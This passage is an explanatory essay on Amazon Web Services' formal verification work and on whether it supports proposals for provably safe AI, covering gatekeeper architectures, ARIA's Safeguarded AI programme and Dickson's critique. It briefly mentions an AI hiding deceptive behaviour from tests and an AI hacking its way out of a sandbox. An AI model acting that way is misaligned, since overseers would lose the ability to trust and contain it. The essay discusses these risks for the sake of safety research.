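# What the AWS verification record implies for assuring software that AI models write or control

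## What AWS verified, and by what methods

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out storage, databases and computing power, and provides the access controls that keep customers' data separate. Since 2011, its engineers have used mathematical specification and proof, as well as ordinary testing, on parts of this cloud.

Some people take AWS's verification record as evidence that engineers could make AI systems provably safe. They mean both the code that AI models write and the agents that companies deploy, which are AI models that act by calling tools such as databases, payment systems or cloud commands. Others reply that AWS proved properties of conventional components whose requirements people had written down. To judge between these views, readers need to know what AWS proved, what it tested, and who wrote the descriptions of correct behavior it checked against.

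### Terms

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated specification. For example, verifying a sorting routine means proving that it sorts every list, not just the lists used to test it. AWS usually speaks of automated reasoning, its name for software that finds or checks logical proofs.

A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of a safety property, that a storage system never loses or corrupts committed data, and one of a liveness property, that the system eventually responds to every request.

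Model checking systematically searches the reachable states of a design for one that violates a property. If two programs share a lock, for example, the model checker tries every order in which they can take their steps and checks whether any order leaves both holding the lock. Such an order is a counterexample to the property that only one program holds the lock at a time.

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data true. If some do, it gives an example. When the formula requires a whole number above 3 and below 5, the solver finds 4, but if the upper limit is lowered to 4, it reports that no solution exists. Engineers prove a property by having the solver search for a violation; if none exists, the property holds. AWS's Zelkova tool uses this method to answer questions about access policies, the machine-readable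 rules on who may do what to which resource under which conditions.

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. For example, it accepts a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, but rejects the same proof if a step is missing. Proof assistants such as Lean and HOL Light combine a checker with tools for writing proofs.

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for the proof to show that the software behaves as intended. In conference slides on its elliptic-curve cryptography, AWS (2024) listed three main assumptions: that its formal model of the processor's instructions matches real processors, that the specification is correct, and that the core of HOL Light is correct. The list omits the compiler because the proof is about the machine code itself.

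Semi-formal methods check software against precise specifications without proving that it meets them in every case. In property-based testing, for example, a program generates millions of random inputs and checks that a stated property holds for each. Runtime monitoring, another semi-formal method, compares what a live system does with what its specification allows.

### Models of designs

AWS began using these methods because one engineer, Chris Newcombe, was dissatisfied that bugs persisted in several distributed systems he had designed and reviewed, despite good engineering. Distributed systems run on many machines that exchange messages and fail independently. Newcombe first tried the specification language Alloy but found it too limited for the data structures he needed. He settled on TLA+, a language by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport that is based on set theory and basic logic.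 A TLA+ specification usually takes a few hundred lines to describe every legal behavior of a system.

TLA+ had its first big success at AWS with DynamoDB, a database that Amazon launched in January 2012 and that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centers. Tim Rath, who created DynamoDB's replication mechanism, had already run extensive fault-injection tests over a simulated network, stressed the system for long periods on real hardware, and written informal proofs that turned up several bugs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on a cluster of ten machines, found that the system could lose data if a particular sequence of failures and recovery steps interleaved with other processing. The shortest trace that exhibited the bug had 35 steps. Rath was convinced that more reviewing and testing would not have found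 it.

By 2015 seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and engineers at every level were getting useful results after two or three weeks of learning it. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, lists results for six of the models. The smallest, 102 lines on volume management for the disk service EBS, exposed three bugs. The largest, 939 lines, was DynamoDB's. Newcombe and colleagues also describe a bug that had passed several design and code reviews and surfaced only after months of testing. The model checker found it in seconds, then showed that the fix the team had designed and reviewed did not work.

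These results concern designs and hold only under certain conditions. Engineers first write an environment model, a formal description of what the design assumes about its surroundings, such as that a working channel delivers its messages or that a process that has not restarted still has its memory. They add the events that can go wrong, from disk errors to mistakes by human operators. The checker then covers every combination of those events for an instance of the system small enough to explore. Newcombe and colleagues judged Rath's instance large enough "to give high confidence", but this is not a proof for all sizes. The checker also detects only violations of the properties that engineers give it. The specification of a lock-free data structure in an internal lock manager did not reveal a liveness bug because nobody had checked liveness.

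A larger gap lies between the design and the program. Engineers who learn about TLA+ usually ask how anyone knows that the code implements the verified design. Newcombe and colleagues replied, "The answer is we do not know." They knew of no tool that could close the gap for systems of Amazon's size. They argued for the method because a broken design almost certainly yields broken code, and because engineers who understand a design write better code and better internal checks.

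Many AWS engineers struggled with TLA+ because it reads like mathematics rather than a program. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025), the fullest survey of the company's methods since the 2015 paper, describes AWS's move to a second language, P. In P, developers write a design as state machines that send each other messages, which is close to how Amazon's programmers already picture their services. AWS has developed P since 2019, and teams working on storage, databases and computing services use it.

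Its best-known use was on S3, the storage service. For its first fourteen years, S3 offered only eventual consistency, which meant that in rare cases a program could write an object, read it back and receive the old version. *Diving Deep on S3 Consistency* (2021), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's technology chief Werner Vogels, explains that writes sometimes went through one part of S3's cache while reads went through another. The S3 team kept the cache for speed and added a component called a witness, which is notified of every change to an object. On each read, the cache checks with the witness whether its copy is current. If not, it fetches the current version from the storage layer.

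S3 receives tens of millions of requests every second, so an error that occurs once in a billion requests would occur many times a day. The team modeled the new protocol in P and removed several design bugs early. The full evidence combined integration tests, deductive proofs of the cache algorithm, model checking of the design, and an extension of the model checking to runnable code. According to All Things Distributed, verification took more work than writing the feature.

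Formal models have also helped AWS make its software faster. Aurora, AWS's relational database engine, needed two network round trips to commit a transaction across several machines. Engineers modeled the commit protocol in P and TLA+ and saw that they could cut this to 1.5 round trips, saving one message in one direction, without giving up any safety property. Brooker and Desai call such stories usual for teams that take up formal methods, because people who can check a risky change before building it will attempt riskier changes. Releases of the S3 index, the part of S3 that looks up where data is stored, also sped up. In AWS's *An unexpected discovery*, Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's Automated Reasoning Group, reports that a formal specification exposed a bug whose cause the engineers had been unable to find for some time. The team afterwards shipped improvements every one to two months,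 up from three or four times a year.

AWS has since narrowed the gap between design and code with PObserve, a 2023 tool that takes the logs of a running system and checks afterwards whether the P specification allows the recorded behavior. It works on test runs and in production. Because this is monitoring, it covers only the executions that occurred.

### Testing code against a model: ShardStore

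ShardStore runs on S3's storage servers and writes customers' data to disk. In 2021 its code changed constantly and ran to more than 40,000 lines of Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. Here AWS examined the production code itself, with weaker tools. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) write that they "do not aim to achieve full formal verification", which they judged impractical for a storage system of that scale and complexity.

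For each component they instead wrote a reference model, a second program with the same interface but a much simpler implementation. For example, ShardStore's index uses an intricate tree structure that survives restarts, while its reference model is a plain lookup table. The test program generates a random sequence of operations (read, write, reclaim space, reboot), applies each one to both versions, and compares the results. It biases the random choices slightly so that it often reads keys that exist. It also injects disk failures. When a sequence fails, the tool shortens it for the engineer. It cut one sequence from 61 operations, including nine crashes, to six operations.

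The team split correctness into cases because no single tool handled all of them. When operations run one at a time without crashes, the code and the model must agree exactly. When the machine crashes, the model specifies which recent writes the code may lose. When operations overlap, a model checker called Loom explores every interleaving of small, critical pieces of code, and another called Shuttle randomly samples interleavings of larger pieces. The team did not check crashes and concurrency together because it found no effective automated way to do so. Availability and performance were also out of scope.

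These checks kept 16 issues from reaching production, though two of those were errors in the reference models. One of the 16 occurred only if a chunk of data was just long enough to spill onto a second disk page, a crash lost only that page, and the lost bytes of a random identifier happened to match the bytes that mark the start of a chunk. A later clean-up would then have misread the damaged chunk as whole and skipped the good one behind it. Few engineers would think to write a test for that. Bornholt and colleagues concede, however, that a clean run means only that the checks could not find a bug. They report one bug that the checks missed because every test used a very large cache, so the code for a cache miss rarely ran. A human reviewer caught it.

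Formal methods experts wrote the first models and test programs, two of them working full time for nine months and a third for three. The storage engineers then took over, and by the time of the paper they were the last to have edited 18% of those lines. AWS's *How automated reasoning helps Amazon S3 innovate at scale* reports that this work added about 13% to the implementation code. The paper gives a higher figure, 20% of the size of the implementation, which is about 13% of the whole code base including unit tests. Either amount is much smaller than in full verification, where published storage projects report three to ten times as much proof as code.

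### Proof about machine code: RSA

AWS's cryptography provides an example of proof in the strict sense. RSA is a widely used encryption and signature scheme, and most of its computation is multiplying very large numbers. Amazon's Graviton2 processor has one unit for multiplication and three for addition, so the engineers used the Karatsuba algorithm, which replaces some multiplications with additions. They also moved part of the remaining work to the chip's vector units. Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster — and faster to deploy* reports that signatures per second rose from 299 to 541 with 2,048-bit keys (81%), from 95 to 127 with 3,072-bit keys (33.5%) and from 42 to 81 with 4,096-bit keys (94.2%). The last figure is the "up to 94 percent" that Brooker and Desai quote.

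The speed came from the new code, and the proof let AWS put code this convoluted into production without the months of review that such changes used to need. Each routine has a specification with a precondition and a postcondition. For the routine that multiplies two 256-bit numbers, the precondition is that the machine code is in memory where the processor is about to run it, and that the inputs *a* and *b* are at two given addresses. The postcondition is that a third address holds *a* × *b* afterwards. A further clause allows the routine to change only certain registers and the result's own space in memory.

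There are 2<sup>512</sup> possible pairs of inputs, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The team wrote a proof in HOL Light that holds for every pair. It uses symbolic execution, which runs the code on the letters *a* and *b* instead of particular numbers until only a mathematical statement remains to be proved.

The proof assumes that Arm hardware behaves as its formal model describes, and the team checked that model extensively against real chips. The proof does not cover timing leaks, in which an attacker learns a secret key from how long a computation takes. AWS guards against these with coding rules, such as never branching on secret data, and some simple tests. The need for proofs also limited performance at one point. An automatic optimizer called SLOTHY increased the code's speed even further, up to 120% above the starting point, but Amazon Science reported that AWS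 had not adopted it because its output was hard to verify. This problem appears to have eased, since the public description of *s2n-bignum*, the library that contains these routines, now lists SLOTHY among its tuning methods and still includes a promise of a machine-checked proof for every function.

AWS similarly replaced the engine that decides whether to allow each request it receives, more than 1.2 billion a second. Engineers wrote a specification of the existing engine's behavior, built a new implementation, and proved it correct against that specification. Cook reports in AWS's post that the new engine is 50% faster and that nobody noticed the switch. "Correct" here largely means faithful to an engine that had been in use for 15 years, whose behavior is much easier to specify than the right behavior of a new system.

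### How AWS built Cedar

Cedar, which AWS introduced in 2023, is an open-source language for writing access policies. In a to-do list application, one Cedar policy might permit the owner of a list to do anything with it, and another might forbid interns from creating lists. When a user asks to do something, Cedar's authorizer evaluates the policies and allows the request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. Its validator checks policies in advance for type errors, such as comparing a user with a number.

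Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, call their process verification-guided development. Cedar's developers first wrote a model of the language in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The model is executable and short, 1,673 lines against 15,693 for the production code. They then proved seven properties of it:

- A forbid policy overrides any permit policy.
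- Without a permit policy that applies, the answer is no.
- Every allowed request satisfies some permit policy.
- Neither the order of the policies nor duplicates among them change the decision.
- Evaluating only the policies relevant to a request gives the same decision as evaluating all of them.
- A policy that passes the validator never causes a type error.
- Every Cedar function terminates.

The property about the validator was by far the hardest to prove, and the validator accounts for more than 4,600 of the 5,714 lines of proof. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs. One would have made the validator run forever on a certain kind of input, and random testing had missed it because it was very unlikely to generate such an input.

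The program that customers run is a separate implementation in Rust, and no proof covers it. A testing tool generates random policies, data and requests, sends them to both the model and the Rust code, and reports any disagreement. It runs for six hours a day on each target, which amounts to millions of inputs for most targets. This testing, together with property-based tests of parts that have no model, found 21 bugs. At least one was in the model, which wrongly rejected a valid way of writing a network address. The parser, which turns the text of a policy into data, has no Lean model, and random tests missed some of its crashes on malformed policies.

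A bug in the `in` operation, which decides, for example, whether a user belongs to a group, shows how much the assurance depends on testing. For a time, the Rust code implemented the operation incorrectly, and the random tests never generated an input that exposed the error. The theorems about the model were all true during that time. The developers fixed the error before they made Cedar public.

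In 2024 Disselkoen and colleagues explained that they did not prove properties of the Rust code directly because verification tools for Rust could not handle much of the standard library, supported only some styles of code and had trouble with scale. They also considered shipping the Lean program itself, but decided against it because too few developers know Lean and faults in its generated code would be hard to trace. Their objection to the Rust tools has since weakened. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes how Amazon now uses Verus, one of the tools they passed over, to prove critical Rust code correct.

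All current Cedar proofs are in Lean. Brooker and Desai describe the first version of the model, which was in Dafny, a language whose tools find many proofs automatically with the help of an SMT solver. The Cedar project proposed moving the model to Lean because Lean is better suited to proofs about the Cedar language as a whole, such as the one about the validator. According to AWS's open-source blog, Lean also runs fast enough for mass testing and has a small trusted base.

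The proofs also cover more of Cedar than they did in 2024. Besides deciding requests, Cedar can check whether a set of policies ever grants anything, or whether two sets are equivalent. It translates the policies into a formula for an SMT solver, and a mistake in the translation could produce a wrong answer. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, proves the translation correct. Her example is a policy that lets every user of a learning platform take introductory computer science courses. The analysis checks whether the policy denies all requests. The solver finds values for which the policy grants a request, and the tool turns them into a readable counterexample in which Alice requests to take "Lean 101".

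Torlak proved that such analyses are sound, meaning that if the answer is "denies everything", no well-formed request gets through, and complete, meaning that every counterexample is real. Completeness took extra care because a solver's raw answer can describe an impossible situation; in the example, one course category was its own ancestor. An earlier attempt in Dafny reached about 8,000 lines while covering only part of the language, and was too fragile to maintain. The Lean version has 21,747 lines of proof, which took 505 hours to write. The solver remains in the trusted base. The internal AWS service that runs these analyses in production is again a Rust translation, which AWS tests against the Lean original every day.

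### How much of the record is proof

AWS openly combines formal and semi-formal methods, as reflected in the subtitle of Brooker and Desai's survey, "Leveraging Formal and Semi-formal Methods". They use what they call an umbrella definition of formal methods, which includes property-based testing, random input generation and runtime monitoring as well as theorem proving. In their view, perhaps the most important use of formal specifications at AWS is to supply the correct answers for tests. They reserve proof for cases where the other methods do not suffice, mainly critical security boundaries. These include Cedar, as well as the Firecracker virtual machine monitor and the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keep customers' virtual machines apart.

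The table lists the main components. People wrote every specification in it, and in most rows those people were either the component's designers or a specialist team working with them.

| Component | Property shown | Who wrote the specification | Evidence | Left out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB replication | No data loss through the modeled failures and recoveries | Rath, who designed it | Model checking of the design | The production code; instances larger than the one checked | Newcombe and colleagues |
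| S3 strong consistency | A read returns the latest write, even when writes overlap | The S3 team | Model checking; proofs of the cache algorithm; tests | A proof of the production code as a whole | All Things Distributed |
| Aurora commit | 1.5 round trips preserve the safety properties | AWS engineers | Design models in P and TLA+ | The production code | Brooker and Desai |
| ShardStore | Stored data matches the reference model | Formal methods experts, then storage engineers | Property-based testing; model checking of code, partly by random sampling | Crashes during concurrent operations; availability; performance | Bornholt and colleagues |
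| RSA on Graviton2 | The machine code computes the right number for every input | Amazon's Automated Reasoning group | Proof in HOL Light | Timing leaks; faults in the chip | Amazon Science |
| AWS authorization engine | The new engine decides as its specification requires | AWS engineers, from the old engine's behavior | Proof | Errors in components the proof assumes correct | AWS |
| Cedar authorizer and validator | Seven properties, among them that forbid overrides permit | Cedar's developers | Proof in Lean about a model; random testing of the Rust code | The parser; a proof of the Rust code | Disselkoen and colleagues |
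| Cedar policy analyses | Answers are sound and complete | Cedar's developers | Proof in Lean; daily random testing of the Rust version | The SMT solver; a proof of the Rust version | Torlak |

Few items in this list have a proof of the code that actually runs. RSA does, and so, by Cook's account, does the authorization engine. For Cedar, the proof covers a model, and random testing checks that the product matches it. For ShardStore, most of the evidence is unusually thorough testing, and AWS's claims for it vary with the audience. The AWS blog post on S3 says the lightweight approach gives "nearly all of the benefits" of formal proof, which is more than the engineers claim in their own paper. The same post presents provably correct systems as the future the company is working toward.

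Even the full proofs rest on assumptions. In AWS's post, Cook says that automated reasoning does not achieve perfection, because a model may wrongly assume that a compiler or processor is free of bugs, or may misdescribe the system's environment. Some failures involve no logical error, such as overloads that get worse because clients keep retrying. In 2015 Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that a tool could predict such failures, and ten years later Brooker and Desai described the tools for this purpose as still at an early stage.

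## The case that AWS's record supports provable safety for AI

The view that AI could be provably safe has a broad and a modest version. In the broad version, developers would prove that an AI system, including its effects on the outside world, stays within stated limits. In the modest version, they would leave the model unverified and prove properties of the infrastructure around it and the code it writes. Both rely on the idea from logic that people can accept a proof from an author they don't trust, as long as they trust the program that checks it.

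### Untrusted authors, trusted checkers

Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) treats a proof as a string of symbols. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid proof can take enormous effort. By contrast, the checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

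Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to help with the search for proofs because they think language models could learn to split a proof into shorter parts that can be searched separately. Good programmers do something similar when they break a large program into functions. If there were only two symbols, a 40-symbol proof would be one of 2<sup>40</sup> strings, about 1.1 trillion. If someone spotted an intermediate result that split the proof into two 20-symbol parts, the search would cover only 2<sup>20</sup> + 2<sup>20</sup> strings, about 2.1 million.

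In *The Great Security Update*, a late 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Byron Cook of AWS describes which parts of a proof AI now supplies. Solvers can already handle programs without loops. When a program has a loop, someone must find an inductive invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts, stays true on every pass and rules out the failure. Suppose a counter starts at 0, grows by 2 on each pass and must never equal 7. The invariant is that the counter is even. A solver easily confirms that 0 is even, that an even number plus 2 is even, and that 7 is not. In real programs, thinking of the invariant is the hard part, and companies often had to hire someone with a doctorate to do it. Now an AI model can propose one. A bad proposal wastes some computing time, but it cannot produce a false proof, because it fails the solver's check.

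A proof's validity therefore doesn't depend on its author's skill or motives. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that even a superintelligent system could not prove a false theorem. Under their proposal, "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." They also want people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI's help, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would not protect anyone.

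### Proof-carrying code

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, a researcher at the organization Beneficial AI Research, would build this arrangement into every powerful computer. Their main tool is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program arrives with a proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications, and the computer checks the proof before it runs the program. They would add hardware that runs only programs whose proofs pass this check, and "provable contracts", which are rules built into secure hardware that determine whether a device such as a drone may act.

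They illustrate the scheme with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. Under their rules, any one of four checks could stop the attack. The design software would not produce the virus without a proof that it was safe for people. Data center chips would not run an uncertified AI program, the DNA synthesizer would not start without a safety proof, and the drones would not take off.

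Tegmark and Omohundro's paper calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" in its subtitle. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. Even the largest computer has a finite number of states, so they reason that if a safety property of such a machine has no proof, some sequence of events violates it, and a sufficiently capable hostile AI may well find that sequence. Testing cannot rule out such a sequence. The logic holds for a fully described machine. But to show that there is only one path, they also need to assume that an attacker would find the flaw in practice and that no other safeguard would stop the attack.

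They would start with requirements that are easy to write down, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, rather than by formalizing "don't harm humans". They also expect most of the powerful systems deployed under this scheme to be ordinary code running algorithms that AI discovered, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify.

### World model, specification, verifier

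Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a more general architecture. Their 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro as well as the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe AI system, in their sense, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that three components produce together:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
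- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, the public would settle the acceptable level of risk by collective deliberation.
- The verifier produces evidence, which others can audit, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The AI itself can remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them.

Two of their examples show how much the difficulty of the world model varies. In the first, a language model translates a C program into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to avoid certain kinds of security hole. The world model needs only the permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. In the second, an AI system screens requests for synthetic DNA and must show that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. This world model has to capture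 how molecular structure relates to disease, which is far more than anyone could write down today. AWS's proofs are much closer to the translation example. Its new authorization engine, for instance, had to match a specification drawn from the old one, and Cook calls proving two programs equivalent one of the easiest tasks in formal methods.

The strongest form of guarantee is a proof that the system always meets the specification, whatever the input. A weaker form is a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation, and a still weaker one is an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. All of these guarantees are relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of errors in that model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability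 at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. When ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. This is one reason to approve an AI system for short periods and verify it again before each renewal, as they suggest. They would also monitor the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and keep a trustworthy backup ready to take over.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Property-based testing is at Level 3, and strong guarantees start at Level 8. AWS's proof of its RSA code meets that standard, but the random testing that connects Cedar's production code to its proven model does not. Much of AWS's work would count as good engineering but not as a strong guarantee.

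Critics object that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. They add that an AI would need accurate predictions to carry out elaborate harmful plans, so if such an AI is possible, good world models should be possible too. This second reply seems weaker, because an attacker needs to predict only the path it takes, while a verifier has to cover every path.

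Because nobody can predict human behavior precisely, they suggest modeling a range of possible behaviors and writing a proof that covers all of them. AWS uses the same method on a smaller scale. Cook says that when its engineers do not know what an outside program will return, they can model it as returning anything and narrow the possibilities later if the proof requires it.

The paper argues that testing is not an adequate substitute for proof. It notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then.

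### Where Safeguarded AI stands

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. According to Ammann's program thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA originally wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

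ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In late 2025 it cancelled the part of the program that would have developed specialized AI systems to use its tools, and put the £18 million for that work into tools instead. Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, though the first-round projects continue to their scheduled end. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who has taken over as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

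The program now has two parts. The first is an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. Its planned database can require a proof for each theorem it stores, so everything in it is true if the checker and the axioms are sound. The second part applies such tools, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems used to communicate over dedicated wires and now do so over the internet. A funding call with a deadline of July 1, 2026 invited some teams to verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

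The program is due to end in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to extend it to energy networks, medical devices and scientific models, but in practice the program has moved from the broad version of provable safety toward the modest one.

### Leaving the model unverified

Omohundro is also closer to the modest version than his paper with Tegmark suggests. In the discussion of a critique by Andrew Dickson, a skeptic of provable safety, a reader asked Omohundro whether anyone could prove that a system like the human brain would always do something safe. He replied, "I'm focused on making sure our infrastructure is safe against AI attacks." He meant software without security holes, cryptography that withstands mathematical attack, hardware that does not leak signals, and social mechanisms that resist manipulation. This goes well beyond anything AWS has attempted. He shares the modest view only in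 part, because his long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure.

Cook and his colleague Marc Brooker, co-author of AWS's 2025 survey of its methods, hold the modest version more fully. Cook begins with the limits of human supervision. In a 2026 interview with the podcast Software Engineering Daily, he points out that people follow rules partly because they do not want to go to jail, and that agents have no such fear. One person also cannot read everything that a thousand agents write.

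He therefore wants organizations to define terms such as confidentiality and availability in formal logic. Software would check each command or program that an agent produces against those rules before it runs. If the rules are wrong, the organization can revise them and replay the agents' past actions to see what would have changed. In December 2025, AWS announced a product of this kind that uses Cedar policies to limit what an agent may do.

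Cook sees this as a continuation of AWS's earlier work. He says a company's family-leave rules resemble an access policy for a storage bucket, and reasoning about cooperating agents resembles reasoning about the cooperating services behind S3's strong consistency. He is most confident about questions with right or wrong answers, such as whether an agent may send money to a certain country. He finds it harder to see how the method would judge whether a remark is offensive or a poem is good.

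A vivid test of confining untrusted software with verified software came from outside AWS. From 2011 to 2016, the US defense research agency DARPA ran a program called HACMS under Kathleen Fisher, who now heads ARIA. As she recounts on The Cognitive Revolution, a team of hired attackers first hacked an unmodified Boeing helicopter that could fly without a pilot. Engineers then rebuilt its software on seL4, a small operating system core proven to prevent code in one compartment from interfering with another. They let the attackers run any code in the camera's compartment and try to bring the helicopter down while two test pilots were flying in it. The attackers kept crashing the camera software, but the rest of the system kept restarting it, and the pilots noticed nothing unusual.

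In the modest version, an AI model would take the place of the camera software. Nobody had needed to verify the attackers' code. But the helicopter could fly without the camera, and the attackers had no authority over the controls. Companies usually deploy agents to act on things that matter. Fisher also thinks an attack through the hardware might still succeed.

The podcast's host asked whether such methods could keep an AI from hacking its way out of a sandbox. Fisher said they would help, and Cook said he had just come from a meeting on the subject. Cook also expects companies to trade some of the added safety for speed and features, much as people drive faster in safer cars.

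### From AWS's record to AI, step by step

Few advocates of the broad version point to AWS. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4 and the verification language Dafny, but neither they nor Dalrymple and colleagues cite AWS's work. Ammann's precedents are HACMS, seL4 and CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it preserves the meaning of programs. Cook himself connects AWS's work to the broad version, and so do commentators. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, for example, praises AWS's "amazingly strong security record" when introducing Cook's work. That record is weak evidence for the value of proof, because AWS also relies on testing, monitoring and other defenses.

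The inference from AWS to AI runs roughly as follows:

1. Mathematical proof has worked on production software at very large scale.
2. Checking a proof is cheap and does not require trust in its author.
3. AI lowers the cost of writing proofs.
4. Engineers can design systems so that they can be verified.
5. So people can safely use code and actions from an AI they do not trust, provided that a verified system checks them first.

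AWS's record is strong evidence that proof can work in production. Its authorization engine makes more than a billion decisions a second. According to Cook, AWS first defined the exact meaning of its policy language so that customers could analyze their own policies. When customers then asked how they could know that AWS interpreted the policies that way, AWS proved the engine correct against the same definition.

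Most of this scale, though, is in how heavily the code is used rather than how large it is. A proof for all inputs covers every request, so heavy traffic does not make the proof harder, but longer and more intricate programs do. By Fisher's figures, seL4 needed about 100,000 lines of proof for 10,000 lines of code. AWS settled for weaker methods on ShardStore. Proofs also need upkeep as code changes. Cook says that renaming a variable can make a three-second proof take 400 seconds, or never finish.

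Checking a proof takes little compute and requires no trust in the author. Both points follow from logic and would be true even if AWS had never verified anything. AWS's cryptographic library is a useful example. The optimizer SLOTHY now helps tune the library, but the proofs are about the finished code, so nobody has to trust SLOTHY.

The claim that AI reduces the work of writing proofs rests mostly on evidence from outside the AWS record, such as the results of AI systems that write proofs in Lean. AWS's earlier work mainly shows how much expert labor proofs required. The team that verified AWS's new hypervisor had, by Cook's estimate, about one formal methods expert for every engineer, and he puts the number of specialists worldwide at perhaps 3,000. He told Software Engineering Daily that the handful of people at Amazon who could operate theorem provers now run thousands of AI proof searches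 at once, a productivity gain of "1000X". Cook is an executive at a company that sells such tools, and he gave no measurements to support his estimate. Ammann treats the question as a bet, writing that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of a system and that AI-enabled tools stand to change that.

AWS's experience is more informative about designing systems for verification. Omohundro argues that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can build systems with verification in mind. This is his answer to skeptics, who often cite Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Cook's career supports Omohundro's argument. Before joining AWS, Cook built a tool that proved that Windows device drivers would not run forever. It worked because a typical driver had only about 60 loops and simple data structures,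 and because users could accept that the tool occasionally failed to produce an answer. At AWS, he began with questions about access policies and virtual networks. Solvers can always answer these questions in principle, and usually do so within 20 seconds.

These examples are all software. The broad version also requires people to design sensors, motors and laboratory equipment so that they can be verified, with proofs that ultimately rest on physics. Omohundro thinks this is feasible because physicists already have a complete formal account of the laws that govern everyday phenomena. AWS's record doesn't test that claim, because its proofs assume that the hardware works.

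## The case that AWS's record does not carry over to AI

Skeptics of provable safety argue that AWS's results don't carry over to AI, though they don't dispute the proofs themselves. A proof applies to a formal description of a system, and AWS worked on components that engineers could describe formally in a few hundred or a few thousand lines. Many of the harms people fear from AI happen in human bodies, markets and conversations, and nobody has such a description of those.

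Andrew Dickson developed this argument at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which criticizes the proposals by Tegmark and Omohundro and by Dalrymple and colleagues. He does not discuss AWS, and his main benchmark is the software that helped NASA land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, answered him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

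### Dickson's five arguments

Dickson first argues that a proof about software does not cover the physical world in which the software runs. NASA's engineers used a tool called PropCheck to show that bugs would not make a Mars lander's software fail. That result did not cover the descent to the surface, or even a faulty transistor in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. He sees the same limit in self-driving cars, where engineers verify properties of the onboard models but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash.

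Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, its only assumption might be that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. A proof that covers every temperature below 50 then holds in reality, as long as the real temperature stays below that limit. The logic is sound, but a model loose enough to be certain to be true may be too loose to prove anything useful. If a traffic model allows pedestrians to do anything, a car can be proved safe only while it is parked.

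Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict precisely what a new virus would do to people, he says, scientists would have to simulate it in a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He thinks misinformation would be even harder to model, because a chatbot's developer cannot know who will repeat an answer or where, and true statements can mislead out of context.

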